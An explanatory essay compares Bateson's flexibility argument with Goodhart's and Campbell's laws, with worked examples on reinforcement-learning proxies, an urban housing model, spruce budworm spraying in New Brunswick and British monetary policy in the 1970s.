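# Bateson's flexibility argument compared with Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

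## Three warnings from the 1970s and the terms needed to compare them

Goodhart's law and Campbell's law both date from the mid-1970s and describe what goes wrong when people steer a complicated system by a number. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, was writing about the money supply, and Donald Campbell, an American social psychologist, about the statistics governments use to judge their own programmes. People now quote the two laws almost interchangeably in education, management and machine learning, where engineers train a system to increase a score. A few years earlier, the anthropologist Gregory Bateson had reached a similar conclusion. He argued that a society which maximizes one variable uses up its *flexibility*, the room left for its variables to change, and then cannot adapt when it has to.

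The three warnings appear from their wording to be different ideas, even though the practical advice in each case is much the same, which is to avoid pushing too hard on one quantity.

### What each of them wrote

Bateson wrote the essay *Ecology and Flexibility in Urban Civilization* for a five-day conference that he convened and chaired in October 1970. The Wenner-Gren Foundation sponsored the conference, titled "Restructuring the Ecology of a Great City", which was held partly to work with planners from the office of John Lindsay, then mayor of New York. Bateson later edited the text, added a section, and published it in his 1972 collection *Steps to an Ecology of Mind*.

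Bateson defined flexibility as "uncommitted potentiality for change". A civilization adopts courses of action that help in the short run, these become routine, and over a longer time they prove disastrous. He called this the paradigm for "extinction by way of loss of flexibility", and thought it "more surely lethal" where people choose what to do "in order to maximize single variables". That remark, which he put in parentheses, is the nearest he came to a law about targets. It isn't about measurement, and the variable may be something people really want more of, such as food.

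Goodhart wrote his paper for a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in July 1975, and it appeared that year in the first volume of *Papers in Monetary Economics*. The British authorities had changed their method of monetary control in 1971, and Goodhart called the experience since then "troublesome and at times unhappy" (*Problems of Monetary Management*, a 1984 reprint of the paper). *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his famous sentence, in which he warned that any "observed statistical regularity" tends to collapse when somebody puts pressure on it for the sake of control. A *statistical regularity* is a relationship between quantities in past data, such as the one between the money people hold and national income.

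Campbell's subject was evaluation research, the study of whether public programmes do any good. He presented a version of his paper at a social psychology conference in Visegrád, Hungary, in May 1974, and the version people usually cite came out in December 1976. *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (Campbell, 1976) sets out what he called "pessimistic laws". The more people use a quantitative indicator for social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes" it describes. These are two laws, one about the indicator and one about what it describes, although people usually call them "Campbell's law", in the singular. He limited both with the words "at least for the U.S. scene" and called his evidence "predominantly anecdotal", but he took it seriously and went on to suspect that the problem was universal.

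### The sentence Goodhart did not write

Most people know Goodhart's law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Strathern (1997) adapted her article on the auditing of British universities from a lecture at Girton College, Cambridge, on 11 March of that year. Her example was the "2.1", or upper second-class degree, which distinguishes less between students the more everyone expects to get one. She took the idea from Keith Hoskin's chapter on the history of accountability, *The ‘awful idea of accountability’* (Hoskin, 1996), which gave Goodhart's law as the rule that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure".

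Goodhart's law concerns a regularity between two quantities, but Strathern's sentence mentions only one. The writer Dan Davies objects to the popular version for this reason in *goodhart as epistemologist*. He points out that a thermostat both measures and targets the temperature of a room, yet temperature remains a good measure of what the thermostat is controlling. The number of smallpox infections likewise remains a good guide to whether a campaign against smallpox is working. Goodhart's difficulty arose because the authorities targeted an intermediate quantity, money, in the hope of moving activity and prices, and the relationship between the two broke down. On this reading, the lesson is to target the thing you care about rather than something you only believe is related to it. Davies adds that this guarantees nothing, since gaming is a wider problem than the one Goodhart described.

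He seems right about the sentence. It is less clear whether Goodhart meant it quite so narrowly, because according to the reprint's abstract, he used British events to illustrate "more general analytical themes" that may be relevant to several countries.

Even *Goodhart's and Campbell's Law are different*, a short 2026 web note whose only purpose is to separate the two laws, attributes Strathern's sentence to Goodhart. The note still draws a useful distinction between Goodhart's law, which concerns the value of a measure, and Campbell's, which concerns the social pressure and corruption that a measure brings on. It also quotes a useful remark from Cat Hicks, that people in the technology industry who cite Goodhart mostly mean Campbell.

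### Who came first

Bateson's statement is the oldest of the three. His conference took place about three and a half years before Campbell spoke in Hungary and nearly five years before Goodhart's paper. His revised text of 1972 also predates both.

Campbell's and Goodhart's warnings came much closer together in time. Jeffery Rodamar examined their order in a 2018 article in *Significance*, *There ought to be a law!*, and concluded that Campbell came first. A page of personal notes online, *Goodhart and Campbell converged independently because postwar technocratic governance created the conditions*, gives Rodamar's dates as May and October 1974 for Campbell's conference papers, with forerunners from about 1969, and July 1975 for Goodhart. This summary is second-hand, but Campbell's own paper agrees with it on two points. A footnote on the opening page mentions the May 1974 conference, and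 when Campbell discusses whether using several indicators at once would ease the problem, he refers to his own 1969 article, in which he had assumed that it would.

Printed dates alone would put Goodhart first. His paper was in print in 1975, while Campbell's is dated December 1976, and later writers often cite a 1979 journal version. However, the 1976 text is a reprint, by permission of a centre at Dartmouth College, and two entries in its reference list place papers from a September 1974 seminar in "this volume", so there was probably an earlier printing. Manheim and Garrabrant say only that Campbell's law "arguably has scholarly precedence". Two years later, in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2020) wrote without that hedge that Campbell noticed the problem first and Goodhart noticed it later, independently.

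Campbell's 1969 remarks came before the New York conference, so if they count, Bateson is earlier only when we compare the finished statements.

Jerome Ravetz made a similar observation in *Scientific Knowledge and Its Social Problems* (1971), though he did not state it as a law. He discussed how people game a system whose goals are complex or subtle. In such a system, a skilled worker can satisfy his own aims at the expense of the task. Campbell himself drew on a 1956 essay about the harmful effects of performance measures and on studies of Soviet industry from the same decade. The observation was old by 1974, and the dispute over priority is about who turned it into a general rule.

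### Whether they knew of one another

There is no sign that any of the three had read the others. Campbell's reference list fills fifteen pages without naming Bateson or Goodhart. The notes that the publisher prints with the abstract of Goodhart's reprint name only works of monetary economics. Bateson's essay is older than the other two papers and could not have drawn on them. (A missing citation is weak evidence, of course. People do not cite everything they have heard in a corridor.)

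The other possibility is a shared source, and the obvious candidate is W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things. Bateson twice writes that he is following Ashby in describing a system as a set of interlinked variables, each with an upper and a lower limit of tolerance. When stress forces a variable close to one of those limits, Bateson calls the system "up tight" in respect of it; a plainer name is *variable at its limit*. Ashby does not appear in Campbell's list or Goodhart's notes. Campbell may have used him elsewhere, but the paper containing the laws offers no evidence of a shared origin in cybernetics.

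The personal notes that summarize Rodamar offer a looser explanation, that postwar governments had relied on quantitative targets for decades and the failures were obvious by the 1970s. This fits Goodhart, who had watched one such scheme from the inside, and Campbell, who wrote about Soviet factories and the methods of Robert McNamara's Pentagon. It fits Bateson less well, since his examples are overpopulation and the exploitation of nature. Any explanation of this kind is also weak, as the notes acknowledge, because one can say of every simultaneous discovery that the time was ripe. The notes go too far in describing Goodhart's and Campbell's laws as "nearly identical", because Goodhart wrote about a relationship that fails when it is used for control, and his sentence doesn't mention cheating.

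No published comparison that includes Bateson has been found. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2023) is the most likely place for one, since it surveys neuroscience, economics and ecology. It cites Goodhart and Campbell, and even a 1970 paper by Ashby and Roger Conant on regulators, but not Bateson. The comparison here is therefore a reconstruction from the original texts, and none of the three men proposed it.

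John and colleagues also argue that the various names all describe one mechanism. Whenever people reward or select by an imperfect proxy, they say, the resulting pressure tends to make the proxy a worse approximation of the goal, though the divergence is often only partial. If they are right, Bateson's flexibility argument either describes this same mechanism or concerns a different problem.

### Proxies and pushing too hard

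The *true objective* is what the people steering a system want from it. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity they use in place of that objective. For example, a firm that wants healthy staff can hand out step counters. Health is the true objective, and the daily step count is the proxy. Once the firm publishes the counts or uses them to make decisions, the proxy is also an *indicator*.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* expresses the same distinction as two functions. For each possible state *s* of a system, *G(s)* is its value under the true goal and *M(s)* is its value on the proxy. A regulator with incomplete knowledge cannot act on *G*, so he sets a threshold *c* and permits only states where *M(s)* is at least *c*. Raising *c* selects more strongly for high proxy values.

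*Overoptimization* means pushing a proxy past the point where the true objective stops improving and begins to fall. If daily steps are a proxy for health, for example, eight thousand may do a clerk good, but fifty thousand will injure his knees. Manheim and Garrabrant use the word more broadly, for any case in which further optimization is "ineffective or harmful". A small calculation shows how these two differ. Suppose the proxy equals the true value plus independent random error, both following a bell curve with the same spread. A state that scores 4 points above average on the proxy is then, on average, only 2 points above average in true value, and the other 2 points are luck. But a stricter threshold still selects better states on average, so the true objective keeps rising however high *c* goes. Under these assumptions, ordinary measurement error makes the proxy overstate the gains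 but doesn't make optimizing it harmful, so something else must happen for the true objective to fall.

### The machine-learning terms

In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries things, receives a number (the reward) for what it did, and adjusts itself to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely. A program learning noughts and crosses might get 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. The *scorer* is whatever turns the program's output into a number, and could be another program, a suite of tests, or a judge.

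The program's *policy* is the set of probabilities with which it chooses its outputs. On an empty board, it might take the centre 70% of the time, a corner 25% and an edge 5%. For a language model, the outputs are pieces of text, and the policy gives the probability of each piece as a reply to a given request. This sense of the word is unrelated to Goodhart's, which refers to the policy of central banks.

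A win at noughts and crosses is much easier to score than a good summary of a news article. Developers therefore show people pairs of summaries, record which one they prefer, and train a second model to predict those judgements. This *reward model* can then score thousands of new summaries without a human reading them. Its score is a proxy for what people think, which is itself a proxy for whether the summary is good. If the judges tended to prefer longer summaries, the reward model may learn to give longer summaries higher scores.

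Two further quantities describe what training has done to a policy. The *KL divergence* (after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler) measures how far the trained policy π has moved from the policy π₀ that it started from:

$$D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_x \pi(x)\,\ln\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}$$

Divergence calculated with natural logarithms is measured in *nats*. For example, a model that can open a summary in only two ways might start by using each half the time. After training, it uses one 90% of the time and the other 10%. The divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. It would be zero if the percentages had not changed.

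*Policy entropy* measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible outputs:

$$H(\pi)=-\sum_x \pi(x)\,\ln \pi(x)$$

In the same example, entropy falls from 0.69 nats, the maximum for two options, to about 0.33. The model has both moved and narrowed, which makes the two changes easy to confuse. If it instead starts at 90/10 and training reverses the preference to 10/90, the policy moves far from its starting point without narrowing, because the KL divergence is about 1.76 nats but entropy is unchanged.

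Entropy is also relevant to Bateson, who wrote that flexibility is to specialization "as entropy is to negentropy" (negative entropy, or order). By flexibility he meant how far a system's variables can still move within their tolerable limits, and a policy with low entropy has not necessarily lost that. A pocket calculator always gives the same answer to 2 + 2, so its output has zero entropy, but allowing other answers would not improve it.

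### Four questions that separate the mechanisms

The firm with the step counters can go wrong in all three ways. Goodhart's problem arises without any cheating. In past data, staff who walked more were healthier, partly because healthy people like walking. Once the firm sets a target, everyone paces the corridor to meet it, and the count no longer distinguishes healthy staff from unhealthy staff. Both of Campbell's laws come true when the firm adds a bonus. One employee corrupts the number by clipping his counter to his dog, and the process is distorted when the lunchtime swimming group folds because swimming earns no steps. Bateson's problem, the loss of flexibility, affects another employee, who really does walk forty thousand steps a day. She has no free evenings left and her joints are close to what they can bear, so when a parent falls ill, she can't give up anything without missing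 the target.

These cases differ in what fails. For Goodhart it is a relationship between two quantities, for Campbell both an indicator and the activity behind it, and for Bateson the capacity to respond to whatever happens next. In Bateson's case the measure itself can stay accurate, as the count on the third employee's wrist does to the end.

The three warnings also differ in who or what causes the failure. The corruption Campbell described requires people with a stake in the number. For Goodhart, pressure from whoever is trying to control the system is enough. Bateson thought that, even without cheating, societies tend to expand into whatever freedom they have left unused, so slack disappears unless somebody guards it.

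Whether a perfect measure would prevent the failure depends on the warning. If the firm could observe health directly, pacing the corridors would be pointless, which is Davies's argument about the thermostat. The bonus would still give people a reason to try to influence the doctor, so for Campbell the measure would have to be incorruptible as well as accurate. Bateson's case depends on what one includes in the true objective. If the objective is health this year, a perfect measure of it would not protect the third employee's evenings. If it includes her ability to cope with whatever comes next year, then the step count was a bad proxy after all, and a defender of the single mechanism can count Bateson's case as an example of it.

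The last question is whether the damage reverses once the pressure stops. If the target is dropped, the corridor will empty within a week. The swimming group will have to find its members again, and worn knees may not recover at all. Developers can restore a trained model from a copy saved before the training, but they then lose whatever the training achieved. The harder test is whether a model can recover what it lost without giving up those gains.

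## Bateson and the city that uses up its room to adapt

Bateson wrote *Ecology and Flexibility in Urban Civilization* for city planners. He asked them to judge a trend mainly by its effect on the city's flexibility, rather than by its effect on, say, population or income. In the conference version of the paper, which the video magazine Radical Software printed in 1971, he admitted that he knew little about Manhattan. He was offering a general theory of living systems, and he considered a civilization to be one of them.

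Bateson began by defining a healthy civilization as one whose flexibility matches that of its environment, so that the two can keep changing slowly together, even in their most basic features. He thought the combined system of people and environment had been growing less stable since the introduction of metals, the wheel and writing. In his account, each new technique for exploiting nature or other people gives a civilization some room to adapt. The civilization then uses up that room and falls when none is left.

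### One variable at its limit

Bateson, following Ashby, gave each variable an upper and a lower limit. Moving past either one leads to discomfort, then illness and finally death. The system adapts by letting the variable move between these limits.

Bateson had already worked out a bodily example in a 1963 paper, *The Role of Somatic Change in Evolution*. A man who goes from sea level to 10,000 feet may begin to pant, and his heart may race. Because he is already breathing harder to cope with the altitude, he has little capacity left to run from danger. If he stays, slower changes in his body adapt him to the altitude. The panting stops, and he can pant again when he needs to. He has recovered his flexibility, but only through a deeper change that wears off slowly once he goes home.

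In a city, a loss of flexibility in one variable spreads to others. Suppose every flat is full, with as many people per room as anyone will tolerate. The council can't empty a street to rebuild the sewers, or take in families from a flooded suburb, because either would crowd the flats further. It has lost the freedom to carry out two sound plans because both depend on spare housing.

Bateson thought that, in extreme cases, a system will accept only changes that shift the limits of the variable under stress. His example was an overpopulated society, which looks for more food, new roads and more houses. These *ad hoc* changes, as he called them, make the crowding more comfortable and so allow it to continue. He expected them to lead to worse ecological trouble in the long run.

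The example is weaker than it looks because more food and more houses do harm only if the population then grows to fill the room they create. That is a claim about how people behave, and it needs its own evidence. Bateson himself had just written that inventions give a civilization flexibility. He also blamed the pathologies of his time partly on a refusal to tolerate epidemics and famine, the "age-old correctives for population excess". By that reasoning, a vaccine uses up flexibility. Perhaps it does, but most people would think the lives saved were worth the lost flexibility, and Bateson offered no way to compare the two.

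### The acrobat

Bateson thought it mattered where in a system the flexibility lies, and that more of it isn't always better. He compared a healthy system to an acrobat on a high wire, who has to keep moving his arms to stay on the wire. If somebody ties his arms, he falls. In the same way, some variables in a system have to move freely so that more important ones can stay where they are.

Bateson thought one could argue that American society had got this the wrong way round over the previous hundred years. It is easier to write laws about the details of behaviour than about the ethical principles on which a society rests. As laws multiply, the acrobat can move his arms less and less but remains free to fall off. However, an acrobat who is still learning needs a safety net, which gives him the freedom to fall, so a society that is building a new system may need to loosen even its most basic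 variables for a while.

The comparison works because everybody knows what an acrobat is trying to do, but it is much less obvious what a city should hold steady. In the version that Radical Software printed, Bateson took up this question in discussing Richard Sennett's book *The Uses of Disorder*, which recommends the disorder of mixed neighbourhoods as a way of growing up. Bateson replied that flexibility is worth having only for the sake of something else, and he asked "flexibility for what?" His answer was the transmission of culture through the family, the school and the church. He left that discussion out of the 1972 book. A planner who would rather protect the water supply, or the right to leave one's family and church, can accept Bateson's account of flexibility and still disagree with him about what to do.

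### A budget that divides

Bateson also used a telephone exchange to illustrate his comparison of flexibility with entropy. An exchange is most specialized, and most rigid, when it is carrying so many calls that one more would probably jam it. It is most flexible when no line is in use. He then described the budget of flexibility as "fractionating", whereas a budget of money or energy is subtractive, but he did not explain the word. The 1971 printing has "multiplicative or fractionating", which clarifies the meaning only slightly.

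He had explained the idea in the 1963 paper on evolution. An organism can live in a certain set of states. One demand on it, such as a mutation, restricts it to a smaller set $s_1$, and a second demand alone would restrict it to $s_2$. Under both, the organism has to live in the overlap, $s_1 \cap s_2$, which is usually smaller than either set and shrinks further with each new demand.

Bateson's telephone exchange shows the difference between the two kinds of budget. An exchange with ten lines, each either busy or idle, has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns of use. If the operator commits one line permanently, 512 patterns remain, and after ten commitments only one remains. Each commitment subtracts one from the number of free lines, as spending does with money, but it halves the number of possible patterns. The base-2 logarithm of the number of patterns gives the number of free lines (log₂ 1,024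 = 10). When the patterns are equally likely, this logarithm is also their entropy in bits. That fits Bateson's 1963 comment that the mathematics of flexibility would resemble that of information theory.

Unlike telephone lines, real demands can overlap or conflict. Two demands may rule out the same states, in which case the second uses up no more flexibility. But if one requires a larger heart and the other a smaller one, no state satisfies both, although the organism could have met either alone. Money is different, because a second bill costs the same whatever the first one was for. Bateson allowed that some living systems are more like money, for instance where several separate controls act on one variable without interfering with one another. A designer who wants slack could therefore build in spare controls.

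Bateson's lack of data is also most evident here. He wrote in 1963 that he knew of no evidence that demands on an organism combine in this multiplicative way, and his 1970 essay contains none either. He described an experiment that would bear on the theory, in which a population first adjusts to one stress and then has to survive a second, but there is no sign in either text that anyone had done it. He also gave flexibility no unit, partly on principle. *A Recursive Vision* (Harries-Jones, 1995) explains that Bateson came to think ecologists should look for patterns of information instead of adding up biomass and energy. But patterns have to be counted too, and to count the states open to New York, a planner would need a list of the city's variables, their limits and the links between them, which nobody has. Formal measures of how many options remain open do exist for much simpler systems.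 Without such a list, a planner can say that a city has lost flexibility but can't say how much, or how close the city is to danger.

### Three variables and a shock

A small constructed example, which is not Bateson's, makes the mechanism definite. Let *x* be the amount of housing in a city, *y* the parkland that competes with it for space, and *z* the industry that competes with it for water. Each can run from 0 to 10, and two limits link them:

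$$x+y\le 12,\qquad x+z\le 12$$

At *x* = 5, *y* and *z* can each go up to 7. On a chart of *y* against *z*, the city can be anywhere in a square of area 49, out of a possible 100. At *x* = 10, *y* and *z* can each go up to only 2, and the area is 4.

Now suppose that a drought and a flood arrive in the same year and lower both limits from 12 to 9.

| Housing (*x*) | Room for *y* and *z* before the shock | Room after the shock |
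|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 × 7 = 49 | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| 8 | 4 × 4 = 16 | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| 10 | 2 × 2 = 4 | none |

The city with *x* = 5 loses two-thirds of its room to adapt but can still meet the new limits. At *x* = 10, no values of *y* and *z* meet those limits, not even zero.

The planners had measured *x* perfectly, and the houses were real homes that people wanted to live in. If the true objective leaves out next year's drought, the failure involved neither cheating nor a bad measure, as with the employee who really did walk forty thousand steps a day.

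The result depends on *x* staying where it is. If the city could lower *x* from 10 to 9 overnight, it would survive, though only barely and with no parks or industry. Houses are hard to remove that fast, so the assumption is reasonable here, but a high *x* would be far less dangerous in a system that can lower it quickly.

The number of linked variables also matters. With two, moving *x* from 5 to 10 cuts the available share of states from 49% to 4%. If ten variables were linked to *x* in the same way, the share would fall from about 3% to one in ten million. This is another example of the fractionating budget. It gives some support to Bateson's worry that a large system can run short of room without anyone noticing, because each variable on its own still has a little.

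### Why maximizing makes it worse

Bateson wrote that loss of flexibility is "more surely lethal" when people maximize single variables, but he gave no argument for this. He added the sentence for the book. The 1971 printing has the rest of the paragraph, on extinction through loss of flexibility, but stops just before that sentence.

In the example with three variables, going from *x* = 5 to 6 uses up about a quarter of the city's remaining room to adapt, and going from 9 to 10 uses up more than half. Planners who want enough housing will stop before the end, but those who want as much as possible will continue to the point where each further unit uses up the largest share of the room that is left.

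According to Bateson, habit keeps people from turning back when they see their room to adapt shrinking. People stop examining an idea that they use often and that keeps working, which frees their attention for newer problems. Other ideas then come to depend on the familiar one, so changing it would mean changing all of them. He pointed out that an idea can pass the same short-term test a thousand times without being true, or useful in the long run.

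Bateson contrasted human plans with the way bodies manage their essential functions. People eat more out of appetite, habit and social convention than from hunger, and breathe more in response to excess carbon dioxide than to a lack of oxygen. If only low blood sugar made people eat, a single fault in that pathway would be fatal. Carbon dioxide is ordinarily a good proxy for the need for oxygen, but a swimmer who breathes hard before a dive may lower his carbon dioxide so far that he faints before he feels short of air. Bateson evidently had no objection to proxies themselves, but he distrusted control through one pathway. He thought planners and engineers were particularly inclined to it because they build things to meet one specified need.

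### Why unused room fills up

Bateson advised keeping every variable near the middle of its range, but he partly took that advice back. Some parts of a society are what he called regenerative, meaning that their growth causes further growth, as when a larger population has more children. These parts expand into any freedom that others leave unused. If a variable stays at a middle value for too long, other variables come to depend on its staying there, and it can no longer move without disturbing them. For example, people will build houses on the flood plain of a river that hasn't flooded for forty years.

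On this view, unused slack disappears. People must either exercise it, as they exercise their bodies by pushing heart and lungs to extremes, or stop neighbouring variables from taking it up. The newsletter article *Encroaching flexibility* applies this to organisations whose staff are always busy and so can't respond to anything urgent. Its remedy is for managers to set aside free time, see that people use it and defend it against new demands. The article draws on its author's experience of working with such organisations and gives no measurements, but most people who have worked in an office will recognise the problem.

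Bateson drew a harsher conclusion for society as a whole. The ecologist has to create flexibility and also stop people from expanding into it, so "his recommendations must be tyrannical". Bateson thought the ecologist was still less of a tyrant than most welfare planners, who tend to add legislation. But he had also complained that too many laws tie the acrobat's arms, and he wanted education and character formation, rather than law, to steady the basic variables. He therefore wanted the ecologist to have authority but distrusted law, the usual means of exercising it. He didn't explain who would appoint this ecologist, or how anyone could correct him if he protected the wrong thing. Such an ecologist would also be a single pathway of control, which is, by Bateson's own argument, a poor way to run anything essential.

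Slack also reduces a city's income in years when nothing goes wrong. Suppose each unit of *x* in the example is worth 1 a year. Over thirty years, the city at *x* = 5 earns 150 whether or not the shock comes. The city at *x* = 10 earns twice as much each year until the limits fall, and then nothing. If the chance of that is 1% a year, it can expect to earn about 258, so the cautious city gives up about 108 in expected income for its safety. At 5% the two cities' expected earnings are nearly equal, and at 10% the city at *x* = 10 can expect only about 86. Anyone who thinks the end of a city is worse than the loss of its income will want more slack than expected income alone would justify. Still, the right amount depends on how likely the shock is, which Bateson never tried to estimate.

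### Spraying the spruce budworm

Bateson's chief example of an ad hoc measure was the insecticide DDT. In testimony to a committee of the Hawaii state senate in March 1970, he described how people had adopted it for good reasons, to grow more food and to protect soldiers from malaria. Industry then invested heavily in making it, the target insects became immune, and the animals that ate those insects died. He said the world had become "addicted". He went too far in places, for example in thinking it reasonably certain that all fish-eating birds were doomed, since ospreys have survived. His general account of dependence on a spray is easier to check in the forests of New Brunswick, in eastern Canada, where foresters had sprayed since the early 1950s and counted the insects every year.

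The spruce budworm is a native moth whose caterpillars eat fir and spruce foliage. It is rare for decades, then so abundant for five to fifteen years that it can kill most of the mature softwood in the areas it attacks. Holling, Dantzig and colleagues (1975) date the province's spraying programme from 1951. In 1952 aircraft sprayed DDT over more than 186,000 hectares in the north. Researchers first hoped to return the insect to its pre-outbreak numbers. The spraying killed a great many larvae but did not achieve this, so the aim became to keep enough foliage on the trees for them to survive, which means spraying year after year while the outbreak lasts. Mott, the scientist who led the campaign in the 1950s, told Northern Woodlands, a forestry magazine, of his unease at being responsible for 6 million acres (2.4 million hectares) of DDT spraying.

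C. S. Holling, the ecologist among the leaders of the 1975 study, and his colleagues agreed that the spraying had kept tree deaths to a minimum, but argued that it had left the province with more forest at risk than it would otherwise have had. The stands most vulnerable to budworm are the older ones dominated by balsam fir. An outbreak that runs its course kills many of those trees and makes way for young ones. Spraying kept the older trees alive, so vulnerable stands came to occupy much of the region. On their account, stopping the spraying became more dangerous the longer it continued.

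This matches Bateson's sequence quite closely, although the match is a reconstruction. The foresters pushed up one variable, the amount of mature softwood left standing. People wanted the timber, and *Lessons for ecological policy design*, by Clark, Jones and Holling, describes the whole problem as one of people and insects competing for the same conifers. The foresters could also measure this variable well enough, because dead firs are easy to recognise. The province lost the freedom to stop spraying, and another variable suffered too. McLaughlin's *Green Shoots* traces the beginnings of modern environmentalism in New Brunswick mainly to opposition to the programme, and says this opposition began among sportsmen's organizations worried about the effect of DDT on Atlantic salmon. The government therefore came under pressure to stop spraying while the forest still seemed to need it.

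Holling had already named the general idea in 1973. *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, which the website Psych Safety summarizes under the same title, separates stability from resilience, two properties that people tend to confuse. *Stability* is how quickly a system returns to equilibrium after a disturbance, and how little it fluctuates. *Resilience* is how much change it can absorb while keeping the same relationships between its populations. The budworm forest is very unstable, and Holling thought it was resilient because of this. Bateson's acrobat is the same kind of system, since he keeps his balance by moving his arms. On this view, a forester who tries to hold the budworm population steady restricts the forest in the way that tying the acrobat's arms would restrict him.

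The weak point is the theory of how budworm populations behave. On the accepted account, a population can settle at either of two levels. Ludwig, Jones and Holling treated this account mathematically in *Qualitative Analysis of Insect Outbreak Systems* (1978). Birds and other natural enemies hold the population at the low level until something releases it, such as a run of warm weather. It then climbs to the high level and stays there until it has eaten its food supply. If that is right, the trees saved by aerial spraying also feed the outbreak and keep it going, which makes more spraying necessary.

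Royama (1984), in *Population Dynamics of the Spruce Budworm Choristoneura Fumiferana*, reanalysed field data from a long study at Green River in New Brunswick and rejected this theory. He found that the province's budworm population had risen and fallen more or less regularly for two centuries, with an average period of about 35 years, rather than having two levels. He argued that the cycle is driven by the death of older larvae from parasites, probably from disease, and above all from a group of causes he couldn't identify and called "the fifth agent", not by food shortage, predators or weather. In his view, populations across the province rise together because they share the same weather, not because outbreaks start in one place and spread. Shared weather can bring separate cycles into step even if the weather itself has no cycle. Moths arriving from elsewhere only speed up a rise that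 has already begun.

If Royama is right, saving the foliage doesn't prolong the outbreak, because hunger wouldn't have ended it anyway. The insects will decline when the cycle turns, and the province can then stop spraying without disaster. The dependence would be real but temporary, more like a course of medicine than an addiction. But his explanation has a large gap, because he could not identify the most important cause of death. For later evidence, Royama, MacKinnon and colleagues (2005), in *Analysis of Spruce Bud Worm Outbreak Cycles in New Brunswick, Canada*, used the annual surveys that had accompanied the spraying since 1952. They acknowledged that nobody had designed these surveys for ecological research, and there is no equivalent unsprayed province for comparison.

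Part of Holling's argument holds even if budworm numbers follow their own cycle, because the damage depends on more than the number of insects. A landscape full of old fir gives the budworm more trees to kill at the next peak. The make-up of the forest does seem to affect the damage. In *The Severity of Budworm-Caused Growth Reductions in Balsam Fir/Spruce Stands*, Campbell, MacLean and Bergeron (2008) studied tree rings from 31 stands in northern New Brunswick and found that the growth lost in the outbreak of 1972 to 1992 varied with the amount of hardwood in the surrounding landscape (this Campbell is a forest scientist, not the psychologist). This doesn't show that decades of spraying made the later outbreak worse, as Holling's account would require.

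The case supports the middle of Bateson's argument better than the end. Foresters did protect one variable with a measure they had to keep repeating, and the harm did spread to other things people valued. But nothing in the record shows that the forest became unable to recover, so "lethal" is too strong a word. How lasting the loss of flexibility was depends on whether Holling or Royama is right, and their dispute still matters in practice. In a Natural Resources Canada research programme, foresters now treat "hot spots" while the insect is still scarce, hoping to avoid an outbreak altogether. They are acting before the variable reaches its limit, as Bateson would have advised, but they also assume that outbreaks spread from particular places, which Royama thought the evidence was against. If they succeed, the old fir will stand for even longer.

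## Goodhart and the British money supply, 1971 to 1980

Goodhart's case is easier to examine than the budworm's. Economists at the Bank of England had expressed the relationship they relied on as a numerical equation, and when it failed, one of them measured the failure quarter by quarter.

The relationship was the *demand for money*, the amount of money people and companies choose to hold, given their incomes, the level of prices and the interest they can earn on other assets. The Bank counted money in two main ways. Narrow money, or M1, was cash plus deposits holders could withdraw on demand. Broad money, or M3, also included deposits people left with a bank for a time to earn interest.

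### Why the Bank trusted its equations

For most of the 1960s British officials paid little attention to the money supply, because the Radcliffe Report, published in 1959 after an official inquiry, had called it an unreliable guide to policy. The International Monetary Fund disagreed, and Britain needed its loans. According to Needham in *The 1981 Budget*, the Bank set up a group in October 1968 to test the Fund's assumption that the demand for money was stable. Goodhart, the main author of the group's final report, wrote in January 1969 that he was "not sorry" to see evidence against the monetarists, the economists who thought that growth in the money supply determined inflation.

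The evidence changed Goodhart's mind on several points. He and his colleague Andrew Crockett published the group's findings in 1970 as *The importance of money*. According to Needham, the group found that the ratio of money to income was fairly stable, that changes in the money stock tended to come before changes in incomes, and that the Bank could influence the demand for money through interest rates.

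Price then studied people and companies separately in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom* (1972). He found that in each quarter people closed only about 40% of the gap between the money they held and the money they wanted to hold, while companies adjusted faster. He concluded that equations of this kind were accurate enough "to be a useful guide for monetary policy".

There were reasons for caution even then. Price had only 28 quarters of data for M3, and prices and real incomes rose together so closely over those years that he could put little confidence in separate estimates of their effects. He estimated that a 1% rise in real income would eventually raise M3 by 1.8% or 2.5%, depending on which interest rate he used. Two years later, Hacche's *The demand for money in the United Kingdom* (1974) put the figure at 0.45%, a quarter of Price's lower estimate. They used different data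 and methods, so the estimates are not strictly comparable, but the gap shows how uncertain the main coefficient in the relationship was.

The Bank nevertheless relied on such equations in its 1971 reform of the banking rules, called Competition and Credit Control. Until then, the authorities had restrained lending by setting a ceiling for each bank. The clearing banks, which were the large high-street banks, also ran a cartel that fixed their interest rates, and paid 2 percentage points below the Bank's own rate on deposit accounts. The reform abolished the ceilings and the cartel in September 1971. The Bank would now control the amount of money by changing interest rates, so it needed to know how much money people would hold at each rate.

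*Competition and Credit Control* (Goodhart, 2014) reproduces a warning Goodhart wrote in February 1971 that the reform would make M3 misleading. He expected the reform to shift deposits on a scale that was very uncertain and might be large, with little meaning for the economy as a whole. He wanted the Bank to concentrate on M1. His colleagues had toned this advice down considerably by the time the Bank's paper reached the Treasury, and nobody acted on it.

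### Ten quarters of forecasts

Hacche set out to discover whether the old relationship had survived the reform. He assumed that the amount of money people want, *M\**, depends on real income *Y*, the price level *P* and an interest rate *r*, and that doubling all prices eventually doubles it:

$$\ln M^*_t=a_0+a_1\ln Y_t+\ln P_t+a_2\ln(1+r_t)$$

He also assumed that people close a fixed share of the gap between actual and desired money each quarter:

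$$\ln M_t-\ln M_{t-1}=(1-\gamma)\,(\ln M^*_t-\ln M_{t-1})$$

Hacche fitted versions of this model to data from the last quarter of 1963 to the third quarter of 1971, just before the reform could have had much effect. For M3, the estimate of γ was about 0.64, so holders closed 36% of the gap in one quarter and about 83% in a year. The equation's standard error, which measures how far it typically missed, was just under 1%.

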